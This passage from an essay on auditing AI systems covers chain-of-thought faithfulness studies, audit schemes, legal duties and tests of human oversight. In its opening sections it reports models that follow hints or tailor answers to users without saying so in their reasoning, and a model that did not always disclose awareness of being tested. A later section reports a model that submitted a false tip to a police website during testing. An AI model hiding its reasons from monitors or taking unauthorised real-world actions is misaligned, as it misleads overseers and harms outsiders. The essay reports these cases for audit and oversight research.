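Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, nearly double Anthropic's 39 percent for the same model. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed in the meantime. But a good part of the difference probably comes from step 4, in which a judge, usually another language model, decides what counts as mentioning a hint. Young's main judge, a Claude model, gave the overall rate of 69.7 percent. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave 82.6 percent on the same texts. For Qwen3.5-27B the two methods gave 68.3 and 98.9 percent. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), which applied three classifiers to these cases, concludes that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model that a single number can capture.

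*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives an example of how hard it can be to judge whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. DeepSeek-R1 answered a contract law question with a sound legal argument for option B. It then added that the hidden tags also gave B, "so that confirms". One judge model rated this faithful because the reasoning mentioned the tags and used them. Another rated it unfaithful because the argument would have reached B without them. Both readings are defensible, so an auditor should decide which rule to apply before looking at any results, and should have people check a sample of the verdicts.

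The post reran Anthropic's test in 2026 on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and several versions of Gemini. All the Claude models still followed hints, though less often than older Claude models, and Fable 5 followed wrong hints more than any other Claude model. These results contradict the documents accompanying some of Anthropic's 2025 models, which said that such tests had stopped working because its newer models hardly used the hints. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them, whereas GPT-5 had been fairly faithful.

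All thirty models were less likely to acknowledge a hint in their reasoning when it was right than when it was wrong, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is an artefact, since a model that switches to the right answer may have solved the problem on its second try. The gap was still 19 points on questions that models never got right without help. In an earlier study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent. Tests that use only wrong hints, like Young's, may therefore overstate how faithful a model is in ordinary use, where most of the information people give it is presumably correct.

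These figures call for some caution. Developers of the newer closed models release only a summary of the reasoning, so the judge could not read the original. An automated system ran the experiments, which a human designed, and the author was about 85 percent confident that the basic conclusions are right.

### Hints in an agent's inbox

A software agent picks up information from emails, documents and databases, so a test that puts a hint in a quiz question is rather far from its usual work. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to that work. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with clues to the user's opinion. The clue was either in the user's message or in a tool result, such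 as a search of the user's email. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as a browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

Gema and colleagues then looked at the answers that followed the user's opinion, and counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. This happened less often for clues from tools than for clues in the message, and less often for raw material than for summaries, in all 15 models. The text of the clue was identical in both places, so the wording can't explain the first difference. They also calculated how often a model tailored its answer without recording it:

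unrecorded tailoring = share of answers that follow the opinion × (1 − share of those that record it)

If half the answers follow the user's opinion and 40 percent of those record the decision to do so, then 30 percent of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the opinion without recording the decision. Depending on the model, this rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for clues from tools than for clues in ordinary messages. An instruction to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the difference in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the difference narrowed mostly because the rate for ordinary messages rose.

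This is probably the most worrying measurement for an auditor of agents, because agents get much of their information through tools. However, the test included only models with public weights, not the closed models that many companies use.

### How much an unmentioned hint proves

Some researchers think these tests are too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's computation is spread over many parallel operations, and that any account of it in words has to be selective and compressed. An unmentioned hint may then show that the explanation is incomplete rather than false. This is a fair point, and it applies to human explanations too. Whether it helps the company depends on what the explanation leaves out. If a loan model's reasoning discusses income at length but omits that the applicant's surname changed the decision, the difference between incomplete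 and unfaithful will matter little to the applicant.

The evidence is also more encouraging for hard tasks. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports that 11 models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but hardly ever did so when using the hint required computation. A model that needs to write out its steps to get an answer has less opportunity to hide them. Written reasoning may therefore be a better guide to a complicated plan than to a small bias. An auditor can check this with a version of the deletion test, by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. According to Young, researchers who did this with earlier Claude models found that the effect varied widely between tasks.

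Developers' assessments are mixed. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 reflected its later behaviour well. In June, it reported that the reasoning of its next model, Mythos 5, was denser and harder to interpret than earlier models', and that the model did not always say so when it was aware of being tested. Reasoning that people can't follow fails the comprehension test even if it is faithful.

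### What standards and the law require

NIST published four principles for explainable AI in 2021. A system should supply reasons for its outputs, the reasons should be meaningful to their audience, they should correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and the system should operate only within the limits of its knowledge. The second and third correspond closely to comprehension and faithfulness, but stability is not among the four. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from 2025, describes methods for achieving explainability and relates them to the needs of different groups. Both documents can help an auditor choose tests, but she will have to set the pass marks herself.

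The law is firmer, at least for decisions about people in the EU. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor credit risk. She asked how the assessment worked. Dun & Bradstreet said little more than that it had given certain data about her equal weighting, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

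The Court held that EU data protection law gives people in her position a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that requirement, and the system's complexity doesn't justify giving no explanation. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. The right covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone, so it applies to the bank's refusal but not to a robot that brakes for a shadow.

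The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, but an individual can hardly check faithfulness from a short letter. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could verify the company's account. The Court of Justice did not require companies to send all that to the customer. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria's general rule against access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with EU law.

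CK's case shows why someone has to make the comparison. The information Dun & Bradstreet sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good.

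## Accountability and how it is traced

A loan applicant can get a true and clear explanation of a refusal and still be stuck with a wrong decision. If the bank refused her because her file lists two payments missed by another customer with the same name, she needs someone at the bank who has the duty and the power to fix the mistake. Inspecting the model reveals almost nothing about this kind of accountability, so the auditor also has to examine the bank and find out who may approve a model, who reads complaints and who can overturn a refusal.

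### The trace test

The most direct method is to follow one decision through the organisation. The auditor should choose the decision herself, because the bank would probably choose one that is easy to trace. She traces the decision about the applicant who scored 0.35 in four steps.

1. She finds the record of the decision, which should contain the data the model used, the model's version, the score, the time and any change a person made.
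2. She finds out who approved that version of the model for lending decisions, and on what evidence.
3. She finds the person who can reverse the refusal, and asks that person to do it on a test account, since a job title doesn't prove that the software gives its holder permission.
4. She has someone complain through the channel that customers use, and sees whether the complaint reaches the person from step 3, and how long it takes.

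At this invented bank, the record is complete and includes the model version, 4.2. The only approval on file is for version 4.0, and the manager who signed it has since left. A team leader in the lending department reverses the test refusal in two minutes. But the complaint goes to a call centre, where staff close it with a standard reply saying the decision was automatic. The bank has an organisation chart, a model policy and a complaints procedure, but the applicant cannot get her refusal corrected because nobody tells the team leader about it.

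One trace could be a fluke, so the auditor would repeat it on a few dozen decisions, including old ones and ones that staff overrode. She can also work backwards from a complaint the bank upheld. If staff corrected that customer's score but left the faulty name-matching in place, the next customer with a common name will have the same problem.

Accountability is harder to trace when several companies share a system. After a warehouse robot injures a worker, the supplier may blame the map that an installer loaded, and the installer may blame the warehouse for moving the shelves. The auditor then has to read the contracts to see whether any contract makes one company accountable to the worker.

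### IEEE's accountability criteria

The CertifAIEd programme has criteria for accountability as well as transparency. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Accountability* defines accountability in terms of taking responsibility for actions, omissions, outcomes and their ethical consequences. It leaves that responsibility with people and organisations because its drafters thought it premature to assign any to machines. The specification lists five drivers of accountability and three inhibitors.

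| Factor | What the organisation must demonstrate | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver: governance | A framework that secures legal and ethical responsibility | Organisation chart that includes the supply chain |
| Driver: clarity of operations | Analysis of how, where and by whom the system will be used | Design specifications, manuals |
| Driver: human oversight | People's ability to understand the system and intervene | Intervention protocol, management sign-off |
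| Driver: user interactions | Users' ability to know about the system, opt out and challenge a decision | A way to reach a human operator |
| Driver: ethical profile | Accountability in line with the organisation's stated values | Register of ethical issues, interviews with staff and partners |
| Inhibitor: random and systematic errors | A process for handling errors, with a measured speed of response | Incident records, a "red button" procedure |
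| Inhibitor: rubber stamping | An ethics policy that staff can carry out and measure | Board minutes, questionnaires from business partners |
| Inhibitor: inadequate or missing records | Records that identify who is responsible | Logs of who did what with the system, how and when |

Several of these items would help with a trace. The logs listed under the last inhibitor provide the material for step 1, and step 4 begins with the means of challenging a decision.

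The same five groups have duties here as for transparency, from developers to regulators, and end users have none. The specification lists all five groups for seven of the eight factors, and all but the regulator for the eighth, clarity of operations. This is awkward for an accountability scheme, because each group can easily leave a shared duty to the others. The assessor therefore has to settle which duties each group has before looking at any evidence.

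An initial risk profile rates the system's impact as low, medium or high, and a higher rating brings more requirements. The specification marks every requirement it lists as mandatory and high-impact, so an outsider cannot tell from it which requirements a low-impact product would have to meet.

Assessors use the same scale of 1 to 5, with 3 as the usual pass mark. The overall score combines the scores for lower-level goals, which can hide a serious gap. If an assessor scored the bank's trace 5 for the record, 2 for the approval, 5 for the power to correct and 1 for the complaint, a plain average would be 3.25, a pass, even though the applicant would have no remedy. The assessor would have to report the complaint channel as a critical finding to prevent that result.

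### The human oversight requirement

Under the third driver, an organisation must show that people can oversee the system throughout its life and that it has limited the harm they might do by intervening. For example, a loan officer who can override the model could use that power to approve loans for friends.

IEEE lists six items of evidence. At the bank, an assessor might look for the following.

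- Explanation tools, built in from the design phase. These could be the lists of reasons that loan officers see next to each score.
- Human review in proportion to the risk. For a chip in a fire alarm or thermostat, IEEE considers a review at design and manufacture enough, with product liability covering later faults. Banking, insurance and hiring software and healthcare robots need review over their whole life.
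- A protocol for human intervention, which would state who may override a score, on what grounds, and who checks the overrides.
- A protocol for a "black box" scenario. IEEE does not elaborate, but this presumably covers what staff do when nobody can explain a result, such as suspending automatic refusals.
- Management's sign-off on the intended use and its risks. The bank's signature for version 4.0 would not cover version 4.2 if the update changed either.
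- A chart showing who is responsible at each stage of the system's life.

Most of this evidence consists of documents, so an assessor could award a 3 without watching anyone overrule the model. Tests of control check whether the people on the chart can overrule it in time.

### ForHumanity's yes-or-no criteria

ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) treats compliance with each criterion as pass or fail instead of scoring it. The verb in the criterion determines what compliance means. "Shall" marks a requirement, and an organisation that fails it gets no certificate. "Should" marks a recommendation, which the organisation may decline if it records that it has accepted a risk and why it finds the risk tolerable. "May" marks a free choice, which the organisation documents with its pros and cons.

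Suppose one criterion is that the bank should have a second officer review every refusal. The bank could decide that this costs too much and still pass, as long as it documents the decision and the risk to applicants. The scheme therefore leaves companies considerable discretion, but an auditor can later find out how they used it.

The manual requires evidence from three stages of a decision. First, the decision-makers must have received an unbiased account of the arguments on each side, including the trade-offs. Second, minutes must outline their debate, and documents must record the conclusion and the level of remaining risk. Third, the organisation must prove that someone carried out the decision by providing a description of the action, confirmation that it is complete and a plan for monitoring.

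If the bank's risk committee decided in January to match customers by date of birth as well as name, the auditor would look for the minutes, the instruction to the software team, the team's confirmation and later figures on mismatches. Minutes alone would not be enough, because ForHumanity considers a safeguard meaningless if people discuss it but don't use it.

Depending on the criterion, auditors may accept contracts, correspondence, internal logs, procedure manuals, public documents and physical testing as evidence. High-level policies do not count as proof of implementation. Physical testing can mean watching staff restore a backup. It can also mean following the records of how the organisation handled an earlier request for personal data, which is very close to a trace test.

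The schemes also require an algorithm risk committee and an ethics committee. An organisation without them can transfer a committee's duties to one officer through a letter that lists the relevant criteria and is signed by the board, the chief executive and the officer. ForHumanity considers this riskier, because one person may lack expertise or leave, and it requires the organisation to disclose the arrangement. However, the letter makes accountability easier to trace, because it names one person who must answer, whereas members of a committee can each blame the others.

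Under a yes-or-no rule, good records cannot make up for a complaint channel that doesn't work. The auditor must still judge whether the evidence for each criterion is sufficient, and a verdict of "compliant" doesn't show how close the decision was. ForHumanity publishes templates and guidance to make these judgements more uniform. Its certificates last 12 months, but a complaint or a change of ownership may require a new audit sooner.

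### From internal audits to legal duties

Both schemes check an organisation's process as well as its product, an approach that technology companies had already tried internally. In 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, several of them at Google, published *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which adapted audit practices from aerospace, medical devices and finance. Their method has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An internal team identifies the system's purpose and possible harms, maps the people involved, and gathers documents such as design records and descriptions of the data. It then tests the system and compares the results with the company's stated principles before launch.

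Internal auditors can see code and talk to engineers, which outsiders often can't do. But they work for the company that wants to launch the product, and that company doesn't have to publish what they find. Internal auditing is therefore better at catching problems early than at reassuring the public.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, turned a similar idea into certifiable requirements for an organisation's AI management system. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, have top management review the results, and correct failures. An annex lists controls, including event logs, a way for staff to report concerns, and a division of responsibilities with suppliers and customers. An organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission in a statement of applicability, so a buyer should read that statement along with the certificate.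 The bank could hold a valid certificate while its model confused two customers, because the auditor checks whether the bank has a working process for finding and correcting such errors, not whether each decision is right.

The EU's AI Act will make part of this compulsory for high-risk systems once its delayed rules start to apply. Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides differently. Providers also need a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

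These duties would support all four steps of a trace, but they leave gaps. A job applicant who learns after seven months that software rejected her may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the log. The Act's requirement that logs identify the people who checked a result applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so an auditor of hiring software may have to find the responsible person from staff rotas and access records.

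### A false tip to the police

An incident in 2026 shows what records need to contain when a software agent affects someone outside the organisation that runs it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved murders. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the message: "I may have information regarding this case." The model also wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank.

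The site's records marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it 81 days after it was submitted, when Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date as 7 October.

The police could not have traced the message themselves. It looked like one from a shy witness, and the blank fields left them nobody to question or complain to. They could find the entry only after Anthropic notified them, so accountability depended entirely on the company's records and its willingness to report what had happened.

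An event data recorder of the kind described earlier would preserve what the model did. An incident record also has to cover what people did, and for this case an auditor would want it to contain:

- the exact instruction to the model, its version, and who approved letting it act on live websites;
- the page, the time and the full text of the submission;
- whether any person or automatic check could have stopped the form before submission;
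- when the company discovered the submission, and how;
- when it told the police, and who made that decision;
- what became of the tip, and what the company changed afterwards.

The date of discovery is particularly important because the dates of the submission and the notice alone don't show whether a company was slow to find a problem or slow to admit it. A company that is slow to find problems needs better monitoring, while one that delays admitting them needs a deadline and a person who must meet it. California's 15-day deadline applies to critical safety incidents, so it probably wouldn't cover a tip that ended up as spam.

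Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. It omits the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request, and some details of each case. Anthropic notified every government agency involved, restricted some of its models' internet access during testing and, as Fortune reports, began changing its training. These corrections are real, but the harm in Philadelphia was small because the tip never reached a detective, so an auditor should not take the outcome as evidence that Anthropic's safeguards worked.

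### New York's experience with compulsory audits

Voluntary schemes attract organisations that expect to pass. In July 2023, under Local Law 144, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an employer using such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. Each violation can cost the employer up to $1,500 a day.

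The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and justifies a closer look. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

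For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the public pages of 391 employers in late 2023, as job seekers would, for up to half an hour each. The students and the research team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They found no report for about 95 percent of the employers. Wright and colleagues call the absence of a report "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether it is a violation or an exemption. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for instance by counting for more than any other criterion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies can therefore use identical software and only one of them need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

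The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study, people in the audit industry reported that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a bad ratio could help someone sue the employer, which could cost far more than the city's fine. Wright and colleagues' data are consistent with employers withholding bad results but cannot prove it.

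A later and larger collection was less flattering. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of them. They also found that 83 percent lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and they calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* more applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in this range:

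s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

The extremes come from assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to the group, and that the tool rejected or selected every one of them. If the tool selects 45 of 100 women, and the rate for men is 0.5, the reported ratio is 0.9. With 40 more applicants of unknown sex, the women's rate could be as low as 45 ÷ 140 = 0.32 or as high as 85 ÷ 140 = 0.61, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.21. On this calculation, 70 percent of the true ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the worst case is unlikely. When they spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent.

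Some audits had little to do with hiring. The law allows test data when real data are too scarce, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so that audit couldn't show how the tool treats anyone.

The New York State comptroller then examined the city department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and concluded in December 2025 that it was "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, so the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, much like step 4 of a trace. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology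 office. It has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

The city's own use of AI raises a similar difficulty. City & State (2026) reports that the comptroller criticized the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its annual report in March documented a record number of tools. That may well be true, but an auditor can't trace a decision made by a tool that an agency never listed.

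### Do audits reward paperwork?

Critics object that audits like these measure how well an organisation produces documents, and much of the evidence above supports that objection. IEEE names rubber stamping as a threat, but the evidence it accepts against it includes organisation charts, annual reports and board minutes, which a company with a good compliance department can supply. New York employers could satisfy the law with a table of ratios that told applicants very little. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that announced which standards a tool had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and they found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

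Documents probably help establish who is responsible even when they don't improve the system. A manager who has signed a statement accepting a risk cannot easily claim later that nobody knew about it, and if the minutes are false, a court can use them as evidence of deception. But this helps mainly after harm has occurred, and only if someone with legal powers asks for the file.

Paperwork is much more useful when someone outside the organisation can compare it with other evidence. The comptroller's staff found 17 potential problems, largely by reading the same documents in which the department had found one, so the department's reading was partly at fault. Gerchick and colleagues similarly noticed the missing data by reading the published audits, and they recommend a central public archive and a standard format so that others can do the same.

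The objection applies most to audits that check only whether a document exists, and much less to those that start from a real decision. A company can write a complaints procedure just for the audit, but it can hardly change whether last year's complaints reached the right person. ForHumanity's demand for proof of implementation and IEEE's measures of how fast an organisation responds to incidents are steps towards checking what organisations actually do.

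An auditor can also count corrections. If the bank received 400 complaints last year, 60 of them concerned real errors, and staff corrected 45 of those errors within a month, the correction rate is 75 percent. A polished policy does not raise this rate, but the bank could raise it by making complaints so difficult to file that only the simplest cases arrive, so the auditor should still send a few unannounced complaints of her own.

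## Control and how human intervention is tested

Control is the ability of people to direct, override or stop a system in time to make a difference. An auditor therefore has to test whether people notice problems and decide what to do, as well as whether the override works. At the invented bank, a team leader reversed a refusal in two minutes, but the auditor had told her which one to reverse. On an ordinary day she would have to find the faulty refusal among hundreds of sound ones.

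### Five conditions that must hold together

Suppose a warehouse robot carrying a pallet veers towards a worker while a shift supervisor watches the fleet on a screen. She can prevent the accident only if

- the screen shows the robot's path (information);
- she recognises that the path is an error and not a detour (understanding);
- she may halt the robot without asking a manager (authority);
- she can act before the robot reaches the worker (time); and
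- the robot halts when she tells it to (obedience).

If each of the five conditions held in 90 percent of emergencies and failures were independent, all five would hold in about 59 percent (0.9⁵). But failures are often connected. A network fault can both freeze the screen and block the stop command, so the auditor also needs to test the whole sequence in a single run.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a similar list: causal power over the system, knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. The last two concern the overseer's state of mind. A supervisor who stops paying attention after six uneventful hours lacks self-control in this sense, and one who cares only about the shift's output lacks fitting intentions.

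Documents provide some evidence on each condition, but a live test usually provides better evidence.

| Condition | Document review | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | List of alerts and screen contents | Cause a harmless fault and see whether and when the screen shows it |
| Understanding | Training records | Mix sound and faulty cases and ask the overseer which need action |
| Authority | Job descriptions, software permissions, bonus rules | Have her halt the system in a busy shift and see how managers react |
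| Time | Staffing plans, response targets | Run an unannounced drill, timed from the fault to a safe halt |
| Obedience | Design documents, earlier test results | Send the stop command while the system is overloaded or has a poor connection |

The time condition comes down to a sum. People have control only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the system to stop < time until harm

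The half-second limit for the warehouse robots covers only the fourth term, the time between the button press and the robot stopping. If a worker needs two seconds to notice a problem, one to decide and three to reach the button, the robot stops after 6.5 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, it travels almost 10 metres in that time. Every robot could therefore pass the stopwatch test even if no worker could stop one in time.

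### Article 14 and ISO/IEC TS 8200

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out the delayed duty of human oversight for high-risk systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the measures in, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to

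- understand its capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output; and
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, migration and border authorities.

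This list has no item on time, so an auditor would have to derive a limit from the general requirement that oversight be effective. The item on automation bias is also awkward to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes responsibility for it as unevenly divided between providers and deployers. The provider must make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many cases they have to clear in an hour, which may well matter more.

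ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification from ISO (2024) and the IEC, describes the mechanisms that oversight depends on. Under the specification, a system is controllable if it can represent its state to a controller well enough to be controlled, and if it accepts and executes the controller's instructions. A control point is a part of the interface, such as a switch, where someone can apply a control. In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. A system that cannot receive or execute feasible instructions is "out of control", even if it is behaving well. The specification treats uncertain states as unsafe.

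The specification recommends that each of a system's states be observable, last long enough to test, and be reachable through defined operations. An auditor can then put a robot into every state its maker lists, such as carrying, charging or updating its map, send the stop command in each, and check that the robot ends in a safe state. Which state is safe depends on the surroundings, since stopping is probably harmless for a robot in an empty aisle but dangerous for a car on a railway crossing.

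A controller under TS 8200 can be a person or another external agent, including a machine, so a system could meet the specification's definition of controllable even if no human could stop it. The specification is mainly guidance for design and use, but it also covers levels of controllability and how to verify and validate controllability.

### Checklists and live trials

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of turning Article 14 into tests. One is a checklist, which an auditor would use to confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. This requires few resources, but all three checks could pass even if the overseer never catches an error.

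Auditors can test human oversight with a checklist, or they can watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. These trials need people who can run experiments, and the results may not carry over from a hospital to a bank, or even to the same bank after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and adding a trial where the answers are unclear. That seems too lenient for a system that can injure people, because a checklist can give a clear but wrong answer about whether oversight works.

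Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always argue afterwards that its form of oversight was the best possible. The auditor can prevent this by agreeing on a minimum detection rate before the trial.

### Tests with planted faults

In a planted-fault test, the auditor inserts known errors into the overseer's normal work and counts how many the overseer stops. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives two precedents from US regulation. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them alongside samples from real patients.

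At the bank, the auditor might take 1,000 loan decisions and alter 50 so that they break the bank's lending rules. She keeps a sealed list of the 50 and intercepts them before they reach any customer. The overseer stops 20 of the faulty decisions and 95 of the 950 sound ones.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

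Three figures follow from the table:

- detection rate = 20 ÷ 50 = 40%
- false alarm rate = 95 ÷ 950 = 10%
- share of interventions that were justified = 20 ÷ 115 ≈ 17%

She does better than chance, since stopping 115 decisions at random would catch about six of the faulty ones. Whether she improves the bank's decisions depends on what happens to the ones she stops. If her intervention sends each case to a colleague who always gets it right, errors fall from 50 to 30, but the colleague has 115 extra cases to review. If her intervention reverses the decision, errors rise from 50 to 125, because the bank is left with the 30 she missed and the 95 sound decisions she reversed.

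Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three increasingly demanding kinds of effective oversight. In handover, people take over when the system fails. In error detection, they identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, they also leave good outputs alone, well enough that person and system together outperform either alone. The bank's overseer detects some errors, but she makes the combined result worse if she reverses decisions directly.

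A low detection rate can mean that she can't tell good decisions from bad ones, or that she hesitates to intervene. Psychologists separate these with a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. Her score, d′, is −0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.03; a score of zero would mean she was guessing. A colleague who stopped 60 percent of the faulty decisions and 22 percent of the sound ones would have nearly the same score. He distinguishes faulty decisions from sound ones about as well as she does, but he intervenes more readily. Better information or training might raise d′, whereas a change in the bonus rules would mostly affect how readily people intervene.

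With only 50 planted faults, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, running from roughly 28 to 54 percent. The share of her interventions that were justified, 17 percent, also depends on how common faults are. If real faults occur five times in 1,000 decisions and her rates stay the same, she will stop two of them along with about 100 sound decisions. Only 2 percent of her interventions will then be justified, and she may reasonably start to doubt her own alarms.

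The choice of faults matters too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test of software that reviews scientific papers, and an auditor could use the same design to test human overseers. Each paper has one clean copy, to check for false alarms, and three copies with planted errors that are subtle, clear or blatant. The 12 errors per paper are spread over the three copies so that no single copy looks implausibly bad. Even a careful test may overstate how well overseers perform, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues note.

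### How often people miss errors

Rare errors are easier to miss than common ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A test in which 5 percent of decisions are faulty may therefore overstate how well an overseer catches faults in a job where they are much rarer.

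A machine that is usually right can make people less attentive. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that failed to announce a few events. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59 percent of those events, compared with 97 percent for students without it, even though both groups could see the events on their instruments.

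Experience only partly protects people from following a system's wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82 and 46 percent correctly. The study resembles a planted-fault test that an auditor might run, and a hospital that relied on its radiologists' seniority to catch wrong suggestions would have failed it.

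People can also add errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, increased the racial disparity in those decisions.

### Taking over an automated vehicle

Some automated cars drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, and then ask the driver to take over. Researchers have measured how long drivers take to do so, mostly in simulators. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or looking at another task, and less time when the situation was urgent or they had practised a takeover in the experiment.

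An average takeover time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, which matters most for safety. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles per hour to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and a car at that speed covers roughly 800 metres in 26 seconds. They had no reason to hurry, so the longest times probably exaggerate the delay in a crisis, but a manufacturer that allows ten seconds still needs to know how many of its customers would take longer.

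A driver who has taken back the wheel may not yet be in control of the car. Gold and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time reacted faster but generally made worse decisions. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. An auditor who times only the first touch of the wheel will pass drivers who are still weaving. Auditors should record when the driver looks up, takes the wheel, and returns the car to a stable path, and should run the test with drivers who have been doing something else for half an hour.

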